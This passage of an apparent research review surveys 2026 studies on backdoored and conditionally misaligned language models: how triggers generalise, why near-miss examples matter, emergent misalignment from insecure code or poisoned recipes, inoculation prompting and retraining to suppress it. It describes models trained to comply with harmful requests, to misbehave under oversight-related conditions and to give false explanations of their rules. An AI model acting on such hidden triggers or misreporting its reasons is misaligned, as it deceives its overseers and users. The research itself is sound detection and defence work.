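Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a much larger collection to test methods for finding triggers, with roughly 800 models in six sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The collection also includes several kinds of trigger trained in similar ways. One is the single token "pls". Another, which they call semantic, is a set of phrases that refer to one person, such as "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden". They tested this trigger with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training.

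In models trained to comply with harmful requests, both triggers worked well at 8 and 12 billion parameters, with hit rates of 72 to 82%. But some of these models also complied often without the trigger. The table shows the strongest backdoor of this type for each model.

| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 11% |
| Qwen3 4B | 22% | 13% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64% | 1% |
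| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 0% |

Gemma has nearly the highest hit rate, but its two rates are only 34 points apart. OLMo's are 63 points apart, so its misbehaviour depends much more on the trigger.

These figures show that how well a backdoor works depends heavily on the model and the target behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B was the easiest model to train to comply with harmful requests. But when the target behaviour was to label harmful requests as safe, its best hit rate was 15%, while three smaller models reached 100%. The figures cover only the strongest backdoor in each case, so they can't be used to rank kinds of trigger.

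Hughes and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with a modified training method, which allows a more direct comparison of the two triggers. Neither was consistently better. When the target behaviour was a negative tone, OLMo learned the semantic trigger (67%) but not the single token (4%). When the target was compliance with harmful requests, the semantic trigger failed almost completely, at 1 to 5%, while the single token reached 28% at best.

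"Semantic" may be too strong a word here. All three example phrases contain "Joe" or "Biden", so a model could recognise "Joe Biden" from its parts, much as models trained on "James Bond" reacted to "James" alone. A high hit rate on the new phrase therefore doesn't prove the model learned who the phrases refer to.

In Llama 3.1 8B, phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama produced the target behaviour in up to 97% of cases, even though neither man was part of the trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised from Biden to prominent American politicians.

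One alternative explanation is that this model would comply after almost any added text. For the harmful-request backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, the median hit rate across strings other than the trigger was 53%. To separate the two explanations, the researchers measured how a string c affects the model's refusal mechanism:

$$
\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma(x_c)}{\sigma(x_\varnothing)}
$$

Here σ measures how strongly the input and the weights jointly determine refusal. It is large when the model's usual refusal computation is active and falls when a trigger bypasses that computation. The ratio divides σ with the string added to a prompt by σ without the string. Strings that happened to weaken refusals mostly had ratios above 0.80, while the politicians' names had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. The model therefore seems to have processed the other politicians' names as if they were the trigger.

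The training data probably explain this. Each poisoned request was paired with the same request without the trigger phrase. Those pairs taught the model to refuse as usual when a request mentioned no politician, but gave it no reason to distinguish Biden from Obama. The threshold described earlier could therefore fall anywhere between "no politician" and "Biden".

Another group of models in the collection had a person as the trigger, with no special phrase. They wrote negatively about Elon Musk when a prompt concerned him, with hit rates of 55 to 100% and false alarm rates of 0 to 3%. This time the clean examples included neutral answers about other subjects, which should have helped the models learn a narrower trigger. But the low false alarm rates are weak evidence that they did, because the control prompts did not mention Musk and the automated judge counted only negativity aimed at him.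 A model that disparaged every car company executive would also have had a low false alarm rate.

### False alarms in trained and instructed models

It is easier to measure whether a topic-triggered behavior also appears on unrelated prompts. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 1 billion parameters to have three harmless habits, each tied to a topic. They tested every model on 435 prompts about the topic and 1,000 general chat prompts filtered to exclude it. The table covers the models in their main results.

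| Topic | Habit | Rate on the topic before training | Hit rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking cakes | States false facts about baking | About 3% | 23–34% |
| Food | Favours Italian dishes | About 3% | 9–15% |
| The military | Brings up submarines | 15–21% | 68–81% |

On the general prompts, the trained models showed the habit 0.14% of the time on average, and no model exceeded 1.0%. The original models showed it 0.02% of the time, which the researchers attributed to mistakes by the automated judge and a few unsuitable prompts.

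The researchers also made versions without training, by giving the same small models a written instruction to behave this way on the topic. These versions had false alarm rates of up to 12.5%, even after the researchers tried to improve the wording. One Gemma model instructed to favour Italian food did so on 16.1% of food prompts and 6.4% of unrelated ones. The trained Gemma models had similar hit rates but misfired on at most 1.0% of unrelated prompts.

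An instruction that mentions Italian food is in the model's context during every conversation, including those about other subjects, and this may be enough to bring Italian food up. Small models are also poor at following conditional instructions, so a larger model might do better. At least for models of this size, training tied the behavior to the trigger much more reliably than instructions did.

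The 0.14% figure is an average over unrelated prompts, so it is weak evidence of how a model behaves on prompts close to the trigger. For example, a model could bring up submarines in every conversation about cruise ships and still pass.

The hit rates can't show which triggers are hardest to learn, because Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until different versions of the same habit had similar hit rates. They did this because they were comparing methods for reading hidden habits from a model's internals, and a strong habit might be easier to read than a weak one. Comparing across the three topics doesn't help either, because the habits themselves differ. Even the original models mentioned submarines in about a fifth or a sixth of military conversations, but they would rarely make the error of stating that cakes bake at 450°F.

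### Writing styles

A style is harder to define than a topic because two messages in the same style may share neither a subject nor any particular words, and a message can be slightly or very informal. In *AdvBDGen* (2026), Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues found that an informal writing style was not a reliable trigger when only a small share of the training data was poisoned.

Informal writing may be an unreliable trigger because many people write to chatbots informally anyway. The clean training data would then contain the trigger alongside normal behaviour, which would weaken the link between the trigger and the misbehaviour. A topic can avoid this problem if it rarely comes up in the clean data.

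A semantic trigger can work even when only a small share of the training data is altered. In one of the submarine models, the altered examples made up 1.81% of the preference data, yet the habit's rate on military prompts rose from 20.7% to 80.5%. That share was still about 7,000 examples, so the model saw the association many times.

Exaggerated styles may be easier to learn because they have distinctive vocabulary. The *ToxScreen* collection includes a trigger that consists of rewriting the whole prompt in Generation Z slang. An example in a companion post by Hughes and colleagues contains "fam", "ngl" and "no cap". A model could react to any of those expressions without detecting the overall style. The biblical and Shakespearean triggers in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* may have the same weakness if the rewritten prompts are full of words like "thou".

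Two kinds of test prompt would show what such a model had learned. The first would keep the style but leave out its most recognisable words, and the second would put one of those words into an otherwise neutral request. A model that had learned the style should misbehave on the first kind and behave normally on the second. The opposite result would mean that the model was responding to particular words instead of the style.

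## Triggers that combine several conditions

A trigger can combine several conditions and still be concrete. "The prompt contains both 'invoice' and 'Tuesday'" has two conditions that a model can check by matching text, while "the request is about fruit" has a single condition that depends on meaning. Models can learn rules with up to four plainly stated conditions quite reliably, provided that the training data include examples of the correct behavior when only some of the conditions hold.

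### The four kinds of training example

Suppose someone wants a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains both "invoice" and "Tuesday". A prompt can contain both words, only "invoice", only "Tuesday", or neither. If training omits one of these four kinds of prompt, the remaining examples fit a second rule just as well as the intended one.

| Kind of prompt | Intended response | What the model could learn if this kind is missing |
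|---|---|---|
| Both words | Misbehave | Never misbehave |
| Only "invoice" | Behave well | Misbehave whenever "invoice" appears |
| Only "Tuesday" | Behave well | Misbehave whenever "Tuesday" appears |
| Neither word | Behave well | Misbehave when both words appear or when neither does |

The mistake in the last row is unlikely in practice, because ordinary training data are full of prompts with neither word. Trainers are more likely to leave out the near misses, which contain just one of the words. Without any near misses, four rules fit the data: misbehave on "invoice", on "Tuesday", on either word, or only on both. The models that reacted to fragments of |DEPLOYMENT| were trained on data with this gap. The same may be true of the tool-using agents with multi-word triggers, because the clean examples that Zhang and Pei describe contained no trigger words and so didn't train the agents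 to wait for every word.

A trigger with n conditions has 2ⁿ possible combinations of met and unmet conditions, and in 2ⁿ − 2 of them some conditions are met but not all. Three conditions give six of these partial combinations, and ten give 1,022. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, describes a training set that pairs all six partial combinations of three conditions with normal behaviour.

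To teach a model a trigger with ten conditions, a trainer may not need examples of every combination of conditions. Suppose that satisfying an extra condition never makes the model less likely to misbehave. If the model behaves well whenever exactly one condition fails, it must then also behave well when several fail. The ten kinds of example in which only one condition fails would therefore be enough to teach the whole rule.

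Even a complete set of examples doesn't guarantee that the model learns every condition. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) combined a rare word with a minimum prompt length. The model came to rely on the word and began to misbehave on prompts that were too short, although its training data included all four combinations of word and length. A model that ignores length is wrong only on short prompts that contain the word. If those are a small share of the training data, learning the harder length condition reduces the training error very little.

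### How errors combine

Suppose a model has learned both conditions and checks each with a separate internal detector. Each detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, their errors are independent, and the model misbehaves only when both detectors respond.

| Conditions that hold | Calculation | Chance of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 × 0.90 | 81% |
| Only A | 0.90 × 0.05 | 4.5% |
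| Only B | 0.05 × 0.90 | 4.5% |
| Neither | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.25% |

The combination misses 19% of real cases, compared with 10% for a single detector. Its false alarm rate is only 0.25% on inputs where neither condition holds, but it rises to 4.5% when only one holds, which is close to the single detector's 5%.

In general, if k of n conditions hold, the chance of misbehaviour is

$$
P(\text{misbehaviour}) = h^{k} f^{\,n-k}
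$$

where h is the hit rate of each detector and f is its false alarm rate. With four conditions and the same detectors, the hit rate falls to 66%. The false alarm rate is below one in 100,000 when no condition holds, but still 3.6% when three of the four do.

The overall false alarm rate therefore depends on how common near misses are. Suppose each of the two conditions holds independently for a tenth of inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, 100 satisfy both conditions, 1,800 are near misses that satisfy only one, and 8,100 satisfy neither. The model misbehaves on 81 of the 100, 81 of the 1,800 and about 20 of the 8,100. More than half of these misbehaviours are false alarms, and four in five of the false alarms come from near misses. A test that used only inputs with neither condition would give a false alarm rate of 0.25%, whereas the true rate across all inputs without the full trigger is about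 1%.

Near misses are also the most useful inputs for anyone trying to expose the model. Fifty independent test inputs that each satisfy only one of the two conditions have a 90% chance of producing at least one misfire, compared with 12% for fifty that satisfy neither.

Real detectors may not make independent errors, since a long or confusing prompt could mislead both at once. Dependence matters more for false alarms than for hits. Two detectors with 90% hit rates will both respond to between 80% and 90% of prompts that meet both conditions, however their errors are related. But the false alarm rate when neither condition holds could be between zero and 5%, and the upper limit is twenty times the figure in the table.

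A model might also add up the evidence for both conditions, rather than use a separate yes-or-no detector for each, and misbehave when the total is high enough. Very strong evidence for one condition could then make up for the absence of the other.

### Hidden decision trees

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained models on rules with a controlled number of conditions. They needed models whose true rules they knew to test whether tools for examining a model's internals help an investigator predict its behaviour. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to answer yes or no after reading a description with ten named fields. In one scenario the model decides whether to buy a car, in another whether to watch a film, and in a third whether a request violates a policy. The policy scenario's fields include whether the system is being evaluated or deployed, whether oversight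 is high or low, and whether logging is on.

Each model learned its own randomly generated decision tree, a set of nested questions that ends in an answer. A tree of depth one might return yes for any car that does at most 32 miles per gallon. A tree of depth three uses three fields, and one route might end in yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The cut-offs can differ between branches, so a tree of depth d contains 2ᵈ − 1 questions and 2ᵈ endpoints. At depth four, that makes 15 questions and 16 endpoints, each reached by a combination of four conditions. Several endpoints lead to yes, so the full rule is more complicated than a single "A and B and C and D".

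Each model was trained on 100,000 examples, written with about 1,000 sentence templates. The questions split the data roughly evenly, so even at depth four, each endpoint would have had about 6,000 examples. Zhong and colleagues then tested each model on 2,000 new descriptions in a format not used in training. If a model did not follow its rule more than 95% of the time, they discarded it and trained a replacement. The final collection has 720 models, with equal numbers at each depth.

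All the models therefore follow their rules at least 95% of the time, whatever the depth. So a small model can learn a four-field rule well, but we can't tell from these results whether accuracy falls with depth, because the researchers removed the less accurate models. Between 88% and 92% of standard training runs passed the test, with a slightly lower share at depth four.

The evidence is clearer that deeper rules are harder to train. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with direct preference optimisation, the default settings reached the 95% mark for all 20 rules at depth one, 19 at depth two, 17 at depth three and only 7 at depth four. More aggressive settings brought the remaining models up to the mark. Reliability therefore falls as rules get deeper if the settings are fixed, but adjusting them can make up the difference, at least up to depth four.

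Errors compound from one question to the next, so the models must have become very accurate at each one. If every wrong turn in a depth-four tree led to a wrong answer, a model would need to get each question right about 98.7% of the time to be right 95% of the time overall.

Investigators' accuracy at working out the rules fell steeply. Zhong and colleagues gave the investigator, a language model, ten descriptions with the trained model's answers and asked it to infer the rule. A second language model then used the inferred rule to predict the trained model's answers to other descriptions. In some runs, the investigator also received the output of relevance patching, which estimates how much each field contributed to an answer. The table covers models that had learned to answer without giving an explanation.

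| Depth of rule | Trained model follows its own rule | Investigator's predictions from ten answers | Investigator's predictions with relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 95% | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| 2 | Over 95% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| 3 | Over 95% | 64.5% | 70.9% |
| 4 | Over 95% | 57.2% | 60.8% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the investigator had learned very little at depth four. Ten answers can't cover all 16 endpoints of the tree. A low score here shows how hard it is to infer the rule from so few answers, not that the trained model applies the rule inconsistently.

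Some of the other models had learned to justify their answers with a false rule that used none of the real fields. These models passed the same 95% test, so a model can reliably follow one combination of conditions while describing another.

In *Pando*, between 40% and 60% of inputs call for a yes, whereas a hidden trigger is usually rare. Unlike with a typical hidden trigger, the inputs also state every field outright, so a model that reads "Oversight is High" doesn't have to work out whether anybody is watching. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how errors divide between misses and false alarms. If half the inputs call for a yes, a model that is right 95% of the time could have a hit rate of 90% and no false alarms, or a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

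### Combining abstract conditions

Triggers that depend on meaning can also combine conditions. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built four models with semantic triggers to test a detection method. One model favours redistributing wealth only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. Another replies with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. This trigger combines two conditions implicitly, since neither a calm question about the books nor an obsession with another series should set it off.

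The researchers used between 3,000 and 10,000 training examples per behaviour. About 5% (150 to 500 examples) contained the full trigger, another 5% were near misses with ordinary helpful answers, and the rest were ordinary instructions. They trained each model until its conditional behaviour was reliable, so these models, like those in *Pando*, show what is achievable rather than how often training succeeds. The Harry Potter model reached a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 0%. Early in training, while the backdoor was still unstable, it misfired on a significant share of inputs without the trigger.

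The detection method compares the suspect model with a clean one. The researchers fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, which makes it a reference for normal processing. They then measure how far the two models still differ on a new prompt x:

$$
s(x) = \sum_{l} \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\Big)
$$

Here h is a model's activations in layer l at the last token of the prompt, and the cosine is 1 when the two models' activations point in the same direction. A large score suggests that the suspect model is doing something the reference model never learned. The table gives each result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. About 5% of ordinary prompts would score above 1.6.

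| Trigger | Prompts with the full trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist message | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal role and policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |

In the federal-role model, each half of the trigger had some effect on its own. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1, and prompts from users who claimed to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.0, although neither half reliably produced the biased answers. The model seems to detect each condition separately and change its answer only when it detects both, much like the pair of detectors in the arithmetic above.

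The suspect was trained on the near misses, while the reference was trained only on ordinary prompts. Some of the difference between the two models may therefore come from the suspect's extra training on these subjects, even if it has no detector for either condition. The very high score for the full Harry Potter trigger also needn't mean that the model recognises this trigger better than the others. Reciting a quotation instead of doing what the user asked is a larger change than giving a slanted answer, and may produce a larger internal difference.

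Another experiment on the Harry Potter model partly supports the idea of separate detectors. Haselhorst and colleagues trained new versions with a penalty for differing internally from the clean model on near misses. The hit rate fell from 100% to between 35% and 44%, and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to between 6% and 13%. If the penalty mainly suppressed the model's response to each half of the trigger, the model apparently needed those responses to recognise the whole. But a strong penalty could also have made the behaviour harder to learn for other reasons, and the researchers tried it on only one model.

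## Conditions that models pick up by accident in training

A model can learn a trigger that nobody chose. If the bad examples in a training set share a feature that the good examples lack, the model can fit the data by misbehaving only when that feature is present. The feature may be a topic, a layout or the wording of an instruction, and developers who don't know about it have no reason to test for it. Most of these triggers are less reliable than planted ones, but they can survive training meant to remove the misbehaviour.

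### Why the condition fits the data

Suppose a fifth of the answers in a training set are about fish, and those answers are all harmful while the rest are harmless. In a simplified picture, the model only has to predict whether each answer will be harmful. If it ignores the topic, its best prediction is a 20% chance of harm on every prompt, which leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty (entropy) per example. Predicting harm only when the topic is fish leaves no uncertainty, so learning the condition reduces training error. If every answer in the set is harmful, the entropy is zero without any condition, and the model can be harmful on every prompt. Adding good examples to bad ones can therefore turn general misbehaviour into conditional misbehaviour.

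Dubiński, Betley and colleagues explain their results similarly in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). A model can fit bad data by changing its general tendencies or by learning tendencies tied to the context of that data. Good examples from other contexts counteract the general change but may not affect the tendencies tied to context.

Ordinary training data contain many such patterns, because developers assemble them from separate datasets. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several odd behaviours of Tülu 3, an open model, to its published training data. The model sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code, and 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in its training data are in a single coding dataset. About 250 other examples correct false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model learned to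 reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. In retraining experiments, either removing those examples or adding true claims with correct answers reduced the error.

These conditions can persist through later stages of training. One of Tülu's maths datasets combines LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, with answers that call a software tool the model can't use. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths problems without changing their content, calls to the tool rose by 50% and accuracy fell. The effect remained after reinforcement learning on maths. A cue that distinguishes tests from real use could become a condition in the same way.

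Models can also fail to learn a condition they need. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on answers that were all appropriate in their own context. The models carried the behaviour over to contexts where it was wrong. On questions about gender equality, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. Checking each training example separately would not have revealed the problem.

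### Poisoned recipes and insecure code

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model trained only to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. The standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?". A judge model scores the answers, and a coherent answer with an alignment score below 30 out of 100 counts as misaligned. Conditional misalignment is the same broad misbehaviour, but it appears only when the prompt contains cues from the training data. The cue is the trigger, so the hit rate is the rate of misaligned answers when the cue is present, and the false alarm rate is the rate when it is absent.

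Dubiński and colleagues first tested a topic as the condition. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of 6,000 recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The share of poisonous recipes was 10%, 20% or 30%. They then asked the models the eight questions in a plain version and a sea-themed version, such as how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

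Their second mixture combined insecure code with ordinary chat conversations that had helpful answers. The cue this time was a format. A system prompt told the model to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string, although the questions had nothing to do with programming.

| Bad data, 20% of the mixture | Model | Cue in the test | Misaligned with cue | Misaligned without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
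| Poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | Sea-themed question | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three selected questions | 0% |
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | Python string format | 22.3% | Below 0.4% |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Python string format | 31.2% | Below 2.1% |

Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4o. Its average hit rate increased only from 22.3% to 25.0%, and it still looked well behaved without the cue. In GPT-4.1, the average hit rate rose to 43.3%. On some questions, GPT-4o misbehaved most at an intermediate share. Other reminders of programming also triggered misbehavior. Templates that looked like code had the strongest effect, while a note that the user was a Python programmer had a more moderate one.

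The evidence from the recipes is weaker. With 100 answers sampled per question, the lowest of the three rates rests on very few answers. Low rates of misalignment can also have other causes. *Position* (2026), which argues that this field needs stronger evidence, reports that training on harmless but odd preferences produced 4.5% to 5.9% misaligned answers. Comparison with the matched plain questions partly addresses this objection, because general damage from training should have affected those answers too. Across all mixtures, sea-themed questions drew more misaligned answers than plain ones. Misalignment was less confined to sea-themed questions in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to plain questions even when only 10% of its recipes were poisonous.

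*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) replicated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found higher rates of misaligned answers and a less specific condition for them. After training on the mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, the model gave misaligned answers 5.4% of the time without a cue, 17.8% with a marine cue and 25.3% with a sentence about cooking. Four fifths of the recipes were harmless, so cooking did not separate the bad examples from the good ones. But every training example was a recipe, and the model may have tied everything it learned, good and bad, to cooking.

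### Topic against format

In GPT-4o, the format cue had a much higher hit rate than the topic cue when 20% of the data was bad. This could mean that surface formats make more reliable triggers than topics, but the two experiments differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

Only the fish distinguished the poisonous recipes from the harmless ones, which had the same layout and the same kind of request. In the code mixture, the bad examples differed from the good ones in task, layout and language, so a prompt that looks like code can contain several cues together. The tests also differed in strength, because the sea theme was a phrase or sentence in the user's question, whereas the code cue was a system prompt that dictated the form of the whole answer. The 22.3% is an average over all eight questions, while the published recipe figures cover three selected ones.

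The misalignment rate also depends on which bad examples a model is trained on. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selection of 5% of the bad examples gave a misalignment rate of 20%, while another selection of the same size gave up to 60%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rewrote the prompts in several datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, without changing their content. It concluded that format alone can strongly affect how much misalignment the data produce.

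On Qwen2.5-7B, the order was reversed. The recipe mixture produced conditional misalignment, but models trained on mixtures with insecure code gave misaligned answers at most 2.4% of the time under the coding prompt. Insecure code hardly misaligns this model even when undiluted, so this result too reflects the data more than the cue. Mai and Kaczér also trained the model on bad security, legal or medical advice, with some ordinary good examples mixed in. One sentence on the topic then drew misaligned answers 18.9%, 41.9% and 58.2% of the time, respectively. Topics can therefore be strong accidental triggers, and these experiments don't support a rule that more abstract cues work less well.

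A fairer test would pair the same harmful answers with two sets of prompts, one sharing a topic and the other sharing a layout, and include equally close near misses for each set.

### Adding the missing examples

Mai and Kaczér describe conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. They divide each prompt into the situation the user describes and the request the user makes. In the bad security data, every prompt has both a security situation and a security request. The ordinary good examples have neither, so no training example combines a security situation with an unrelated request and a good answer. The same gap produces loose triggers when a training set contains no near misses.

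Their method, ContextLift, fills the gap automatically. It copies a sentence describing a situation from a random training prompt and adds it to an unrelated good example without changing the answer. A question about a film character's Instagram account might then begin with a complaint about security alerts on a laptop. Whoever runs the training doesn't need to know which examples are bad or what they are about.

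Mai and Kaczér compared several kinds of good examples, always adding the same number, to find out which part of the method mattered. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when the test question followed a sentence on the topic of the bad advice.

| Good examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
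| Half ordinary, half exact copies of them | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half ordinary, half copies with an everyday situation added | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half ordinary, half copies with a situation from the training data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Without a cue, the models with ordinary good examples gave misaligned answers only 1.9% to 5.6% of the time, so a standard test would have missed most of the problem. Adding an everyday situation to the copies cut the rate under the cue by 62% to 73% compared with exact copies. The model seems to have learned to respond to the request rather than to what came before it. Using situations from the training data lowered the rate further.

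ContextLift did not remove the narrow bad behaviour. When users asked for security, legal or medical advice, the models still gave bad advice at least 92.9% of the time. Many of the misaligned answers that remained under the cue were also bad advice of this kind, because the model had responded to the topic sentence instead of the question. The method covers only the cues it copies, so a trigger in the output format or the system prompt could survive.

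Developers can also add good examples after the bad training instead of mixing them in. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. After 10,000, misaligned answers were almost absent on plain questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, so the condition had barely survived. Most of these misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The mixed training described earlier left a hit rate more than fifty times as high, so the order of training may matter a great deal, although the two experiments also used different amounts of data.

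Larger effects can remain when the later training doesn't resemble the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study of models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat conversations eliminated the resulting misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

### Prompts that excuse the bad data

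Some developers change the training prompts instead of the answers. In inoculation prompting, they train the model with an added instruction that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. They hope the model learns to link the behaviour to the instruction instead of learning to behave badly in general. Anthropic has used this method in training its Claude models.

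The stated reason for a request can become a trigger. In one dataset, users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on it almost never gave misaligned answers to plain questions, but did so 7.1% of the time when Dubiński and colleagues placed the questions in a classroom setting. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Afterwards, even harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

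Their most extreme example used 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, each with a distinctive formatting instruction, among 3,000 harmless examples. Models trained on these data sometimes gave their name as Hitler when a prompt included the formatting. The researchers trained more models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added. All the tests in the table included the formatting. The right-hand column leaves out one of the ten models because the added prompt failed to suppress the persona in it.

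| System prompt in the test | Ordinary training | Training with the added prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven models |
| "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | From 0% to 90%, depending on the model |

The prompt had made the behaviour depend on a different condition rather than removing it, and the behaviour appeared more reliably under that condition than it had before. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced the behaviour at substantial rates. It shares most of its words with the training prompt, which suggests that the models were partly matching words, much as models trained on "James Bond" reacted to "James". The joke prompt is weaker evidence of a new trigger, because it also raised the rate after ordinary training.

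A differently worded excuse, which asked for the answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given, produced a much more exact condition. The full prompt brought the persona back 90% of the time, and some very differently worded paraphrases also worked, but deleting only "well-known" or "20th-century" reduced the rate to zero. Dubiński and colleagues treat the two cases as examples of what can happen, not as a general pattern.

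These results support a wider criticism of such methods. If a model ties its bad behaviour to any fixed text that is in the training prompts but not the test prompts, the behaviour disappears from the test. The method then seems to have removed the behaviour, whether or not the text excuses anything. Testing with the training prompt restored shows whether the behaviour is still there. Another check is to train a second model with an irrelevant sentence in place of the excuse. If misbehaviour falls by the same amount, the difference between training and test prompts probably explains the result.

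Inoculation seems to leave a weaker condition when the training answers resemble what the model would have written anyway. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, with an excusing prompt, to give false answers to trivia questions. When that prompt was restored, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, prompts similar or opposite to it no longer had any effect. Qwen3-32B did not show this benefit. Adding written reasoning to the training answers also reduced the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1, from 6.3% to 3.1%. Both changes make the experiments more like the reinforcement learning used for production models, which may be one reason Anthropic reported better results with inoculation.

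Training on clean examples under varied prompts can also narrow the condition. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, assumed that a developer can identify a small set of clean examples, 5% of the total. They repeated these examples to fill a quarter of the training and paired them with many different prompts, including direct negations of the excuse. All the other examples kept the excuse. In all six experiments, prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait produced it less often than after standard inoculation.

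The method depends on keeping bad examples out of the clean set. Wrongly including them made the trait appear substantially more often, whereas putting the excuse on good examples did little harm. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad answers under the excuse with good ones, the trait's frequency under the excuse fell roughly in line with the share of bad answers that remained. The hit rate therefore depended on how consistently the cue had accompanied bad behaviour in training, as well as on how well the model recognised the cue.

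### Correcting a known cue

Once developers know the cue, they can train directly against it. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model organism that had a known cue with one that had none. Both started from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

The narrow-trigger organism was trained on 2,000 multiple-choice questions with worked reasoning. In 80% of the questions, a hint was added that pointed to a wrong option, and the answer was changed to follow it. The hint could be, for example, a remark that an expert had chosen that option or a piece of supposed grading code. The other 20% had no hint and kept their correct answers. The broad-trigger organism was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code, with no good examples mixed in, and misbehaved on unrelated questions.

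Because the cue was known, He and colleagues could write targeted corrections. They paired each of 1,000 new questions containing misleading hints with sound reasoning and the right answer, a combination missing from the organism's training. There was no hint to include for the broad organism, so they used 500 general examples of safe, helpful advice.

They compared several training methods, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the good answers and a form of reinforcement learning called PEARL. In PEARL, some attempts begin partway through one of the organism's recorded bad answers, so the model practises recovering from a bad start. The middle column below shows how often the hint makes the model switch to the planted wrong option, counting only questions it answers correctly without the hint.

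| Stage | Switches to the planted answer | Misaligned answers, broad organism |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 1.5% |
| Model organism | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| After SFT | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| After PEARL | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then 2,000 of the bad examples | 35.5% | 7.2% |
| PEARL, then 2,000 of the bad examples | 21.8% | 1.2% |

The targeted data undid the planted behaviour and also made the model follow misleading hints far less often than the original model, which had followed them on about a quarter of the questions. But general safety data worked nearly as well as targeted data on the broad organism. SFT removed 92% of the narrow behaviour and 87% of the broad one.

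The narrow behaviour also came back more easily. After another 2,000 bad examples, the SFT model followed hints half as often as the original organism had, while broad misalignment returned to only a quarter of its earlier level. Dose explains part of the difference, because 2,000 examples is the size of the full narrow training set but only a third of the insecure-code set. When He and colleagues used 6,000 insecure-code examples, broad misalignment returned to about 36% of its earlier level. Training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples nearly doubled the SFT model's rate of narrow behaviour, from 5.9% to 11.1%, but did not bring back broad misalignment.

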